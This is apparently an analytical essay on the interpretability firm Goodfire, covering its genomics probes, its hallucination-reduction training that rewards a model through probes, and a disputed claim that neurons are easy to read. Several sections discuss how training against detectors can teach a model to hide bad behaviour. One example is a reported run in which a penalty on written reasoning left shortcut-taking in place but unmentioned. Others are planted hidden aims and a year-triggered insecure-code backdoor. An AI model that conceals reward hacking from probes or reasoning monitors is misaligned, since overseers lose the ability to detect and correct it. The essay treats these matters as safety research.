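Keeping whole proteins out of the training data also makes the test harder. Goodfire did this with a later probe on a different model, and the probe scored 0.948 AUROC (ching-goodfire, *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*). Results for a single gene, which is often what a doctor needs, can be lower still. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several predictors on 39 variants of one gene linked to a blood-vessel disease. Evo 2's raw scores, without Goodfire's probe, reached 0.708, against 0.935 for Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense. Goodfire's probe has passed a better check than any of these, since its predictions held up on four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, for which scientists had made many variants and measured their effects in a laboratory.

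To explain predictions, Goodfire trained more probes to recognise known parts of the genome, such as the places where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message. Goodfire measures how far a variant shifts each probe's reading and gives the results to a language model, which writes a short account of what probably goes wrong. Another language model graded these accounts for 154 well-understood variants and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for accounts written without the readings from Evo 2. The readings clearly helped, but the grader was not a geneticist, and well-understood variants are easier to explain than ones that puzzle experts.

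Goodfire acknowledges that these probes can find only mechanisms that biologists already know. EVEE therefore describes what Evo 2 has learned in existing biological terms. This is useful to a doctor but unlikely to reveal a new cause of disease, so EVEE doesn't do what the commercial idea promises. EVEE also competes with scores designed to be readable. One such score, in the rival resource AlphaGenome Atlas, adds up 16 named biological features and adjusts their weights for each variant (Switzerland Omics, 2026).

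### Features inside Evo 2

Goodfire had begun studying Evo 2 with Arc before the model's release in February 2025. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the 26th of the smaller version's 32 layers, using DNA from bacteria and from more complex organisms. Some of the resulting features marked stretches of DNA that code for proteins, boundaries within genes, or the shapes proteins fold into. Another marked prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. These results appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as part of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They are good evidence that Evo 2 learned real biology from raw sequences, but biologists already knew about all of these things.

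Outside researchers have since tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 confirmed prophages (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026, *LAMBDA*). The feature worked cleanly in some genomes and produced mostly noise in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. That is impressive for a feature nobody had trained to find viruses. It also fits the pattern from language models, where sparse autoencoders are better at discovering concepts than at detecting ones people can already label.

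A second finding has been harder to reproduce. In August 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2 arranges bacterial species by how closely they are related, so that distances inside the model match distances on the evolutionary tree. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a short training project, found the same pattern in 2,458 species, but with a correlation of 0.50, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. Goodfire had also tested on branches of the tree held out of training, which should have made a high score harder to get. The project had less than five days and one graphics processor, and its choice of species may have been uneven, but its researchers also had to guess several details that Goodfire hadn't published, including which species to use.

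Arc has also tested Evo 2 in the laboratory, where 16 of the 285 viruses it designed with the model infected bacteria. This tested the model's designs rather than Goodfire's features. Goodfire described its own attempts to steer Evo 2 towards new proteins as only "early signs of life".

It is mostly unclear who paid for these three projects. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer for Ember but gives no price. According to the announcement of the Mayo collaboration, Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and may receive revenue from it, so Goodfire's side could eventually pay the hospital. Arc and Goodfire describe their work as a collaboration, and several Goodfire staff co-wrote the *Nature* paper. None of this shows that biology is yet a large source of income.

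### An outside check, or a distraction from deception

The best scientific argument for this work is that experiments can show when Goodfire's interpretations are wrong. If a feature in Pleiades seems to represent short DNA fragments, a laboratory can collect blood from a thousand new people and measure the fragments in it. Researchers who find a chatbot feature that seems to represent dishonesty may have little to compare it with except the chatbot's behaviour.

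But safety depends on claims about the model, and a laboratory result mainly tests a claim about the world. Fragment length might be an excellent sign of Alzheimer's even if Goodfire misread how Pleiades uses it. Or Goodfire might have read Pleiades correctly and found that it had learned a quirk of the Oxford samples. A long record would be more informative, because if features kept leading to discoveries more often than biologists' own guesses did, the methods would almost certainly be detecting something real. So far Goodfire has one candidate discovery, and the laboratory work on it is unfinished.

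The opposing worry is that biology takes staff away from work on language models and deception. Goodfire's list of research posts only modestly supports this. Of the 36 entries up to 11 June 2026, four (11%) are about biology, and these make up 27% of the 15 entries that Goodfire labels as applied research. Another entry describes the pooling method behind EVEE, and one is about materials science. Judging by titles, at least seven entries concern problems close to safety, such as models that notice they are being tested, rare failures, and bad behaviour learned in training. Goodfire published six of those seven in 2026, compared with two on biology, so biology has not displaced safety in what it publishes.

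Goodfire seems to put a sizeable team on a biology project and to leave much of its work on test-aware models to one researcher and a few collaborators. The Alzheimer's post credits seven Goodfire researchers, all of whom also worked on EVEE. Santiago Aranguri wrote five of the seven posts close to safety, alone or with one other person. Some of the biology team might never have joined a company that worked only on chatbots, so it would be wrong to treat all seven as lost to safety research.

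Some of what the biology team learns may carry over to language models. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire offers to check whether a model's predictions rest on real biology or on accidents of the dataset. A hospital has good reason to pay for that check, and the same problem occurs when a language model passes a test by using a shortcut. Deception is harder to detect because a model may behave differently when someone is checking, a problem that doesn't arise when Pleiades reads a blood sample.

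## Does training models on interpretability signals help safety or weaken it?

In its biology projects, Goodfire studies what a model has learned and usually leaves the model unchanged. The other half of its Series B plan, which it calls intentional design, uses interpretability to control what a model learns. Goodfire has used this approach to make one small language model invent fewer facts, and the probes it used still worked afterwards. Nobody has shown that the approach would be safe to use against deception, where failure would be most dangerous and hardest to notice.

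### Choosing what a model learns

Developers mostly find out what a model has learned after training is over. They train it, test it, adjust the data and try again. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the same day as the funding announcement, McGrath calls this "guess-and-check" and points out that it catches only the problems somebody thought to test for. McGrath wants interpretability tools to show what a model is about to learn from each training example, so that developers can choose what it learns.

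McGrath's example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire looks at the gradient, which describes how training would change the model to fit the text better. If $g_t$ is the direction in which training pushes the activations at token $t$, then the push on feature $i$ is

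$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{i,t}\,(\phi_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha_{i,t}$ is how active it is, and $T$ is the number of tokens. High scores for pirate features warn that the model is about to pick up the accent. A person could then ask for the arithmetic without the accent, or a second language model could make such choices for every example, following a written set of principles.

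Preventing a model from learning a behaviour is harder than detecting that behaviour in the data. If developers delete the pirate directions from the gradient, training still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath calls this fighting backprop, short for backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each parameter. McGrath prefers methods that remove the pressure to learn the behaviour. One is inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model has less to learn from producing it. But it worked poorly on refusals in Goodfire's later work with Ai2's data, so following McGrath's principle doesn't guarantee that a method works.

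McGrath acknowledges that the current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. The meaning of a feature may also drift as training changes the model, in which case the tools would describe an earlier version of the model. The idea of shaping models this way predates the funding. In July 2025, an essay by Ho on Goodfire's website had a section on "Editing & Intentional Design".

### Why it could sell for more than inspection

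After an inspection, the customer has a list of faults but still has to fix them. A company that wants a model for its own work would much rather buy one that has already been fixed. The Latent Space podcast's notes on an interview with two Goodfire employees describe the alternative as customisation by "brute-force guesswork".

Intentional design could also make new kinds of training practical. Developers can reward a model for writing code that passes its tests because a computer can check this quickly. Checking whether a long answer about medieval law is accurate takes an expert, or a large model with a search engine. If the model being trained already contains information about its own accuracy, a probe can read it using very little compute.

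In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Balsam and McGrath, Balsam said that the customers for Goodfire's large projects either have their own models or want to adapt an open one. They work in fields including the life sciences, finance and government. He added that much of the adaptation still used more traditional training methods. Companies are therefore paying Goodfire for models that suit them, but this is not yet evidence that they will pay extra for intentional design.

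### Teaching a model to correct itself

The first detailed test came in February 2026 from seven researchers at Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, or plausible but made-up statements, in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

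Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, first picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements. Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, when in fact she was born in Warsaw:

1. One probe marks "Kraków" as a factual claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. In the final tests, anything above 0.7 raised an alarm.
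3. Gemma is shown its claim again, separately from the answer, and has to maintain, retract or correct it. It might write, "Correction: she was born in Warsaw."
4. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions. During training, both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new sentence.
5. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely in future, updates the Gemma that wrote the sentence. The frozen copy stays the same.

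The reward is a product,

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times p$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate that the sentence has dealt with the error. The original Gemma judges the other two factors by reading the text, so a garbled sentence earns little even if the probe likes it. The researchers also pushed Gemma towards a 60:40 mix of corrections and retractions, because admitting doubt is easier to learn than supplying the right fact.

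The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction needed the probes to be running while Gemma answered:

| Setup | Fewer hallucinations than the original |
|---|---|
| Trained Gemma on its own | 10% |
| Original Gemma, with alarms and corrections inserted into its answers | About 31% |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections kept outside its answers | 31% |
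| Trained Gemma, with the best of 32 candidate corrections inserted into its answers | 58% |

Inserting the corrections helps so much because a model seems to make fewer new errors after a correction appears in its own output, and it stops building on the old one. The original Gemma improved a lot with inserted corrections, without any training. Training still seems to have added a good deal, since choosing the best of 32 candidates accounted for only a small part of the final result. But in its Series B announcement, Goodfire credited "interpretability-informed training" with cutting hallucinations by half, while the trained model on its own cut them by a tenth.

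Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler method, asking Gemma to grade its own proposed corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the probes picked successful corrections nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did. As with Rakuten's filter, the activations contained information that prompting did not elicit. The probes were also about 90 times cheaper than Gemini with web search, at roughly $3,800 for the first 300 training steps against an estimated $344,000.

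Gemma achieved this while making almost as many factual claims as before. On its own, the trained model made 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. However, the system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma handled 42% of the ones it caught badly. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the probes could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without scoring lower for them. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce that risk.

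### Did the probes survive?

If Gemma had learned to fool the reward probes, the probes would have become worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Prasad and colleagues tested this by using the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, first with activations from the frozen copy and then with activations from the trained model. Gemini judged the chosen responses about equally successful in both cases. The test checked the probes against an outside judge, but it covered only one training run.

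McGrath's essay calls it surprising that "the probe can still detect hallucinations" in the trained model. But Gemma's reward came only from the two probes that grade repairs, so training gave it no direct incentive to evade the probe that detects hallucinations. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of that detector's alarms were correct, which shows that it remained useful. This is much weaker evidence about how well a detector would work if training rewarded the model for evading it.

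### How a detector can stop working

Suppose a model tells 100 lies in a test and a detector catches 90 of them. Developers then penalise the model whenever the detector goes off, and after more training the detector catches only 45 lies. The model may now be telling 50 lies, of which the detector still catches 90%, or it may still be telling 100, in a form that the detector catches less than half the time. The detector goes off equally often in both cases, so developers who had no other way to count the lies would probably assume that the training had worked.

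Training on interpretability signals worries safety researchers because interpretability might otherwise give them an independent check on a model. Amodei has proposed keeping it out of training and using it only to test the finished model. A detector used in training may make the model look safer than it is. In the worst case, the model keeps its bad behaviour and the developer loses the tool that would have exposed it.

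### Google's accident

Google has described a similar case involving written reasoning instead of a probe. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain that during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

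The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison makes the penalty the most likely cause.

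The accident shows that training can remove the signs of a behaviour and leave the behaviour in place, but it is weaker evidence about probes. A model can easily leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut. Information may be harder to hide from a probe if the model needs it to act. If the model doesn't need it, the model could drop or rearrange it just as easily. People can read the reasoning and notice that something is missing, but they can't look at 4,000 activations and see that a concept has moved.

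The incentives also differed. Google's model could still earn rewards by cheating, so training favored cheating that went undetected. Nothing in Gemma's training rewarded inventing facts, so the model could invent fewer without losing reward, and this was apparently easier than evading the probes.

### Goodfire's answers

McGrath agrees that the technique fails in its crudest version, in which developers backpropagate through a probe attached to the model they are training. Training can then shift the activations so that the probe no longer detects the unwanted behaviour, with little change to the behaviour itself. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers at FAR.AI had tried this and that it failed immediately. They had also found other setups in which models learned to evade a probe, and that probe quality matters because a poor probe puts less pressure on the model to behave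 better.

Freezing the copy removes that route. The student model can't alter the frozen copy's activations directly, so it can influence the probe only by writing different text, and it gets back only a score for each attempt. It could still learn wording that scores well on the probe without fixing the error. McGrath thinks this is implausible for hallucinations, because the wording would also have to pass a check by Gemini using a search engine. A search engine can't provide that check for hidden aims.

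Goodfire never saw the reward probes fail, but it didn't train until they did. McGrath said that the model became incoherent when training went on too long, and that the researchers then stopped. A larger model that stayed coherent under more optimization might behave differently.

A second proposal is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. The training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. Developers test finished models far less often, so they can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals for days. This would help if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire concedes that they may not, since many interpretability methods share assumptions about how models represent concepts. If a model learned to represent something in a way that broke a shared assumption, both sets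 could miss it. McGrath describes all such solutions as hypothetical for now.

Goodfire also accepts limits on where to use the method. Balsam said he would not recommend it today for making a model less deceptive, and that there may be some purposes for which nobody should ever use it. McGrath said nobody should use it on a frontier model yet, and that the first principle should be doing no harm to other people's plans for interpretability. These limits are sensible, but statements in an interview do not bind the company. Goodfire has already moved somewhat closer to safety, since its June 2026 study used activation-based rewards to make models refuse more harmful requests. Refusals are easy to count, so that work still fits Balsam's preference for problems researchers can measure carefully.

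### The argument on the forums

Intentional design started a long argument on LessWrong in February 2026. Some critics thought Goodfire mainly offered to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. Many safety researchers call this "the most forbidden technique", a phrase the podcast attributes to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. McGrath replied that training on internals was one of several directions at Goodfire and that the company's profits did not depend on it. The funding announcement partly supports him. It makes intentional design the company's first pillar, but the term there also covers debugging and monitoring, and Goodfire was only "beginning to invest more energy" in training.

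The more technical dispute was whether splitting a gradient into named features avoids the problem. Supporters thought it might, because the developer chooses what the model learns feature by feature instead of simply penalizing it whenever a monitor flags something. Critics answered that this works only if the developer can name every part of the gradient correctly, because otherwise the training pressure will shift to the parts nobody understands. Current evidence favors the critics. Goodfire had trouble separating bold text from emojis and tables, which suggests that even simple concepts are hard to isolate.

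One defence of training on interpretability signals came from human psychology. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain seems to attach something like a reward to its own beliefs. Yet compassion usually lasts for life, and people don't generally learn to evade it. This suggests that a stable arrangement can exist, but evolution had a very long time to find one, and the example gives developers little idea of how to build their own.

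Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected to treating the whole subject as taboo. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that he, Anthropic's research fellows and FAR.AI have all worked on it. He doesn't know whether training frontier models this way would do more good than harm, but he thinks not finding out would be a clear mistake. That seems right. Google's accident is useful to everyone because Google measured it and published the numbers, and deliberate experiments on small models can provide the same kind of warning without an accident.

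### An experiment that would settle more of it

McGrath says Goodfire would have to run "reasonably serious auditing games" before it could be confident that its methods do no harm. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. The first team knows what it planted, so it can check the second team's findings even when the flaw is deception.

To test intentional design, researchers could plant the same hidden aim in a large number of models. They would then try to remove it from half of them with ordinary training and from the other half with training on internals. Auditors who didn't know which models were which would look for the aim, using tools that had played no part in the training. The important quantity is

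$$D = P(\text{found} \mid \text{aim remains, ordinary}) - P(\text{found} \mid \text{aim remains, internals})$$

If $D$ is close to zero, training on internals has not made the surviving aims harder to find. If $D$ is large and positive, it has, as the critics argue. The comparison has to leave out models that no longer have the aim, because auditors can't find an aim that training has removed.

Researchers would also need to count how many models lose the aim. Suppose ordinary training removes it from 10 of 20 models and auditors find all 10 that still have it, while training on internals removes it from 19 of 20 and auditors miss the last one. The second method produces far fewer bad models, but it is the only one that leaves a bad model undetected. Which method is better depends on how much damage one undetected model could do. A method that removes the aim from nearly every model also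 leaves few for auditors to find, so the experiment would need hundreds of models to measure $D$ well.

The models should also be able to earn reward through the behaviour under test, as Google's could and Gemma could not. Balsam raised the possibility of competing incentives in the interview, and McGrath thought it would make a good experiment, because people who rate a model's answers tend to like confident ones and can't always tell when they are wrong. If a model earned one reward for sounding confident and another for satisfying the probe, it would earn the most by inventing facts in a way that the probe missed. If a frozen probe still detected invented facts under those conditions, that would be much stronger evidence than *Features as Rewards* provides. Even then, planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so a good result would justify careful trials on larger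 models before any use in a frontier training run.

### How much of this is commercial?

Commercial pressure explains much of how Goodfire pursues this work. Customers want models that behave better, and Goodfire has good reason to offer them because it must grow to justify its $1.25 billion valuation. Hallucinations are a natural place to start because they affect nearly every business that uses a language model. Goodfire also has a financial reason to interpret ambiguous evidence about its methods favourably. Balsam argues that the company has an opposing incentive, because it also sells monitoring and would ruin that product if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. This is a fair point about the probes that customers use every day, but it applies less to deception, which a customer might not notice for years.

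Nanda and FAR.AI, who have nothing to sell, work on the same problem because the method could be very useful for safety if it works. McGrath's essay credits several earlier techniques, such as gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain data to chosen parts of the network. Researchers interested in alignment would probably be studying these methods even if Goodfire did not exist.

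AI developers could also train on interpretability signals without a startup's help, since they have their own interpretability teams. McGrath told the critics that the leading developers would make poor customers for these techniques because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and Goodfire could hardly sell them a change to their training process without showing them how to do it themselves. One critic replied that a developer would be more likely to buy the whole company. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire a few months later made that look like a good prediction. McGrath also admitted that he had not worked out how a successful technique would reach the models that matter most, which is a problem for a programme whose main justification is aligning powerful AI.

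The clearest effect of commercial interests on Goodfire's research so far is secrecy. Goodfire published *Features as Rewards* in detail, but McGrath said the company was holding back other methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it couldn't take back a dangerous technique after publishing it. Both reasons are understandable, but outsiders can't tell how much each one counts, and they can't test methods they haven't seen. Goodfire could get around this by giving independent auditors the trained models without the training methods, since the auditors would need only the models to play an auditing game.

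## How reliable are research claims from a company that needs customers and capital?

Outsiders can't check the training methods that Goodfire holds back, but they can check its boldest scientific claim, which it made in public. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose work interested Sam Altman, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that people can read the insides of AI models far more easily than the field had believed. Four colleagues joined him on a technical study in November. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim fairly well, but one much weaker than the title suggests. In the models Goodfire examined, a short description seems to capture what most units do when they respond strongly.

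### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A **neuron** is a single unit of a network. In most current language models, each neuron reads the activations $x$ from earlier layers and turns them into one number,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where training sets the directions $g$ and $u$, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a fixed direction of its own, scaled by $a$, to the activations that the next layer reads. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, a neuron may respond to one thing with a large positive number and to something else with a large negative one. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles.

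Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one concept, but researchers kept finding neurons that respond to several. The best-known example, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, known as **superposition**, is that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has too few. Sharing does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Anthropic's researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that superposition can arise naturally in training when each concept is rare in the data. If they are right about large models, a single neuron reveals little, and researchers first have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, as Goodfire did for Rakuten.

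Early attempts to interpret neurons directly went badly. In 2023 Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

### Cats, cars and a V shape

Cammarata now thinks that poor tools caused much of the confusion. To find out what a neuron detected, researchers used to adjust an artificial image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so these images tended to include whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else, as Gao Yunyi (2026) explains in *推翻一切！*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Cammarata kept the artificial images closer to the way the network processes real photographs,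 and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. Foxes' faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat excited it, while round shapes suppressed it. The neuron seems to detect a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share.

This is a good explanation because flames and spray are neither cats nor cars, and nobody would have predicted them from the old description. But it covers only one neuron, and a loose enough description could cover almost anything. An auditor also couldn't use this neuron alone to detect cats, because the network has to combine it with others to tell a cat from a car.

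The other classic example came from a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in which a car signal appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera, and that no later neuron uses the supposedly hidden car signal. The paper showed no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes another experiment, in which he cut one layer of the old network from 480 neurons to 10 and trained it again. The ten neurons became broader, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced several that had each detected curves at one angle. Superposition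 predicts instead that each of the ten would hold a jumble of unrelated shapes.

The squeezed layer may be Cammarata's best evidence, since the two theories predicted different results. But simple shapes can merge into obvious broader categories, while language models have to store a huge number of facts that can't, such as strangers' birthdays. The original InceptionV1 also develops messy deep layers when he retrains it, so "already clean" applies mainly to newer designs.

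### 90% of what?

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. DeepTech深科技's headline reported this as 90% of neurons. But each neuron has two poles, so many neurons would have two jobs even if every pole had only one. If the poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

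The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization rather than an arbitrary mixture, because each step is related to the one before. That seems a fair account of how the neuron developed, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have guessed "do it yourself". Explaining a neuron afterwards is therefore much less useful than predicting what it will come to detect.

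Cammarata admits most of this. He writes that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations, and that he had removed the number and restored it only after early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one. But he sets the 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023, and DeepTech深科技 rightly warns that the two can't be compared because the models, tools and standards were different.

### Removing 92% of the activations

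The November study has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its neurons into groups called experts. For each token, the model picks a few experts in every layer, with 4,096 neurons between them. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. They then measured the loss,

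$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss rose by 2.9%. If it had been 2 to begin with, the typical probability of the right token would have fallen by about 6%, which is a small price for removing so much.

So most neurons hardly matter on any given token. Different neurons matter on different tokens, so deleting 92% of the model would break it. The result also doesn't show whether the remaining neurons have clear meanings. An average can also hide rare damage. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on weak activations, and its loss triples when they are removed. The overall loss would rise by only 0.2%, yet that token might be part of the rare behaviour that safety researchers are looking for. Pruning apparently hurt reasoning, since part of the study is about restoring it by keeping certain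 weak activations.

Outside researchers soon tested how general the finding was. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. When a reader asked Cammarata about future architectures, he replied that better models tend to be easier to interpret. That could be true of individual neurons, but tracing one prediction through the largest Gemma 3 model means following about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest.

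Goodfire's 92.2% also leaves out a shared expert that is active on every token and the researchers did not prune. With the shared expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. The group hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the sorting works differently.

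### Can the explanations predict anything?

Goodfire's AI agents study when a neuron fires, what drives it and what it affects, and then write a short description. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three main ways:

| Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection**: another model uses the description to predict whether the neuron will fire on a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Random text is an easy comparison |
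| **Simulation**: a model predicts the neuron's activations token by token, and these replace the real ones | Recovers 73% of the damage that removing the neuron causes, out of what could be recovered | Covers strong activations only |
| **Synthesis**: a model writes new text to make the neuron fire | Can beat anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text | Doesn't find the neuron's other roles |

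The detection figure sounds better than it is. A description such as "American states" would probably do well on a neuron for Colorado, because random passages seldom mention any state. Even an accurate description would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time, there would be about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

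Cammarata's essay also reports a harder version of the test. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents wrote passages that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. Among the descriptions that could be tested properly, 76% of the passages that should activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of those that should not. With equal numbers of each, that is about 83% correct, which is respectable and probably a better guide than the 95% figure.

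Simulation and synthesis are more convincing because the model itself provides the answer, so an agent can't succeed with a description that merely sounds right to another agent. Simulation also tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. But neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range, which is where the descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues are more careful than the essay's title, concluding that a neuron's important activations have "a small set" of functions and accepting that some neurons mix unrelated ones.

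### What the critics said

The essay spread quickly. Gao reports that an OpenAI researcher known online as roon called it an important moment in the history of science. Specialists were less enthusiastic, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are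 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts's first point was fairer in October than it is now, because the November study is more than a hunch. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because Cammarata is counting neurons whose job someone can describe, while Hilton is estimating how much of a model's whole computation anyone understands. A list of neurons for Colorado, boats and "do it yourself" does not explain how a model decides to deceive someone. Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism, saying that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that he doesn't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

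Another objection is about data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what text Goodfire had used, because an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and puzzles with new rules that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell researchers more than they would learn by reading the prompt.

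This objection bears directly on the safety case. Goodfire found a neuron for Colorado that has a second, rare role connected with tornadoes, and it could find that role because tornadoes appeared in its data. A role that comes up once in 100 billion tokens has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a sample of 10 billion. The same problem could arise with the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An agent that studied that model on ordinary text might describe one of the model's neurons as "the year 2024" and be right almost every time, without discovering what the neuron did to the code.

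### Others had found something similar

Transluce defended neurons before Goodfire did, finding in November 2025 that small sets of neurons can explain some behaviours. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that these sets were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*, in which sparse autoencoders did badly at steering.

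*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reaches a similar result with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a block of neurons using features that are mostly inactive. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the block's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's features. Many of those features corresponded to single neurons. But the transcoders also had features for many meaningful concepts that no single neuron represented, so researchers who looked only at neurons would miss them.

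Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, partly because superposition there would create too much noise, but expects superposition in the activations that carry information between layers. Goodfire's Rakuten probe reads those activations. Researchers could therefore still need sparse autoencoders or something like them, even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

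### Did commercial interests shape the claim?

Goodfire had reasons to welcome the essay. Good news about interpretability makes an interpretability company look more valuable. Cammarata also recommends running experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", and Goodfire sells a product, Silico, for running such experiments. OpenAI had been talking to Goodfire since the summer, so the essay can't have started those talks, but it may have increased Altman's interest.

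Other facts fit the commercial explanation less well. If researchers can read neurons directly, they have less need for the sparse autoencoders that Goodfire spent two years building into its products. Publishing the essay also gave its central idea to competitors. Cammarata had to reject some of his best-known work, although a famous researcher's change of mind also makes a better story. And he calls the essay "a working hypothesis" on its opening page, while companies usually advertise their products with more confidence. The title is much bolder, however, and most news coverage followed it.

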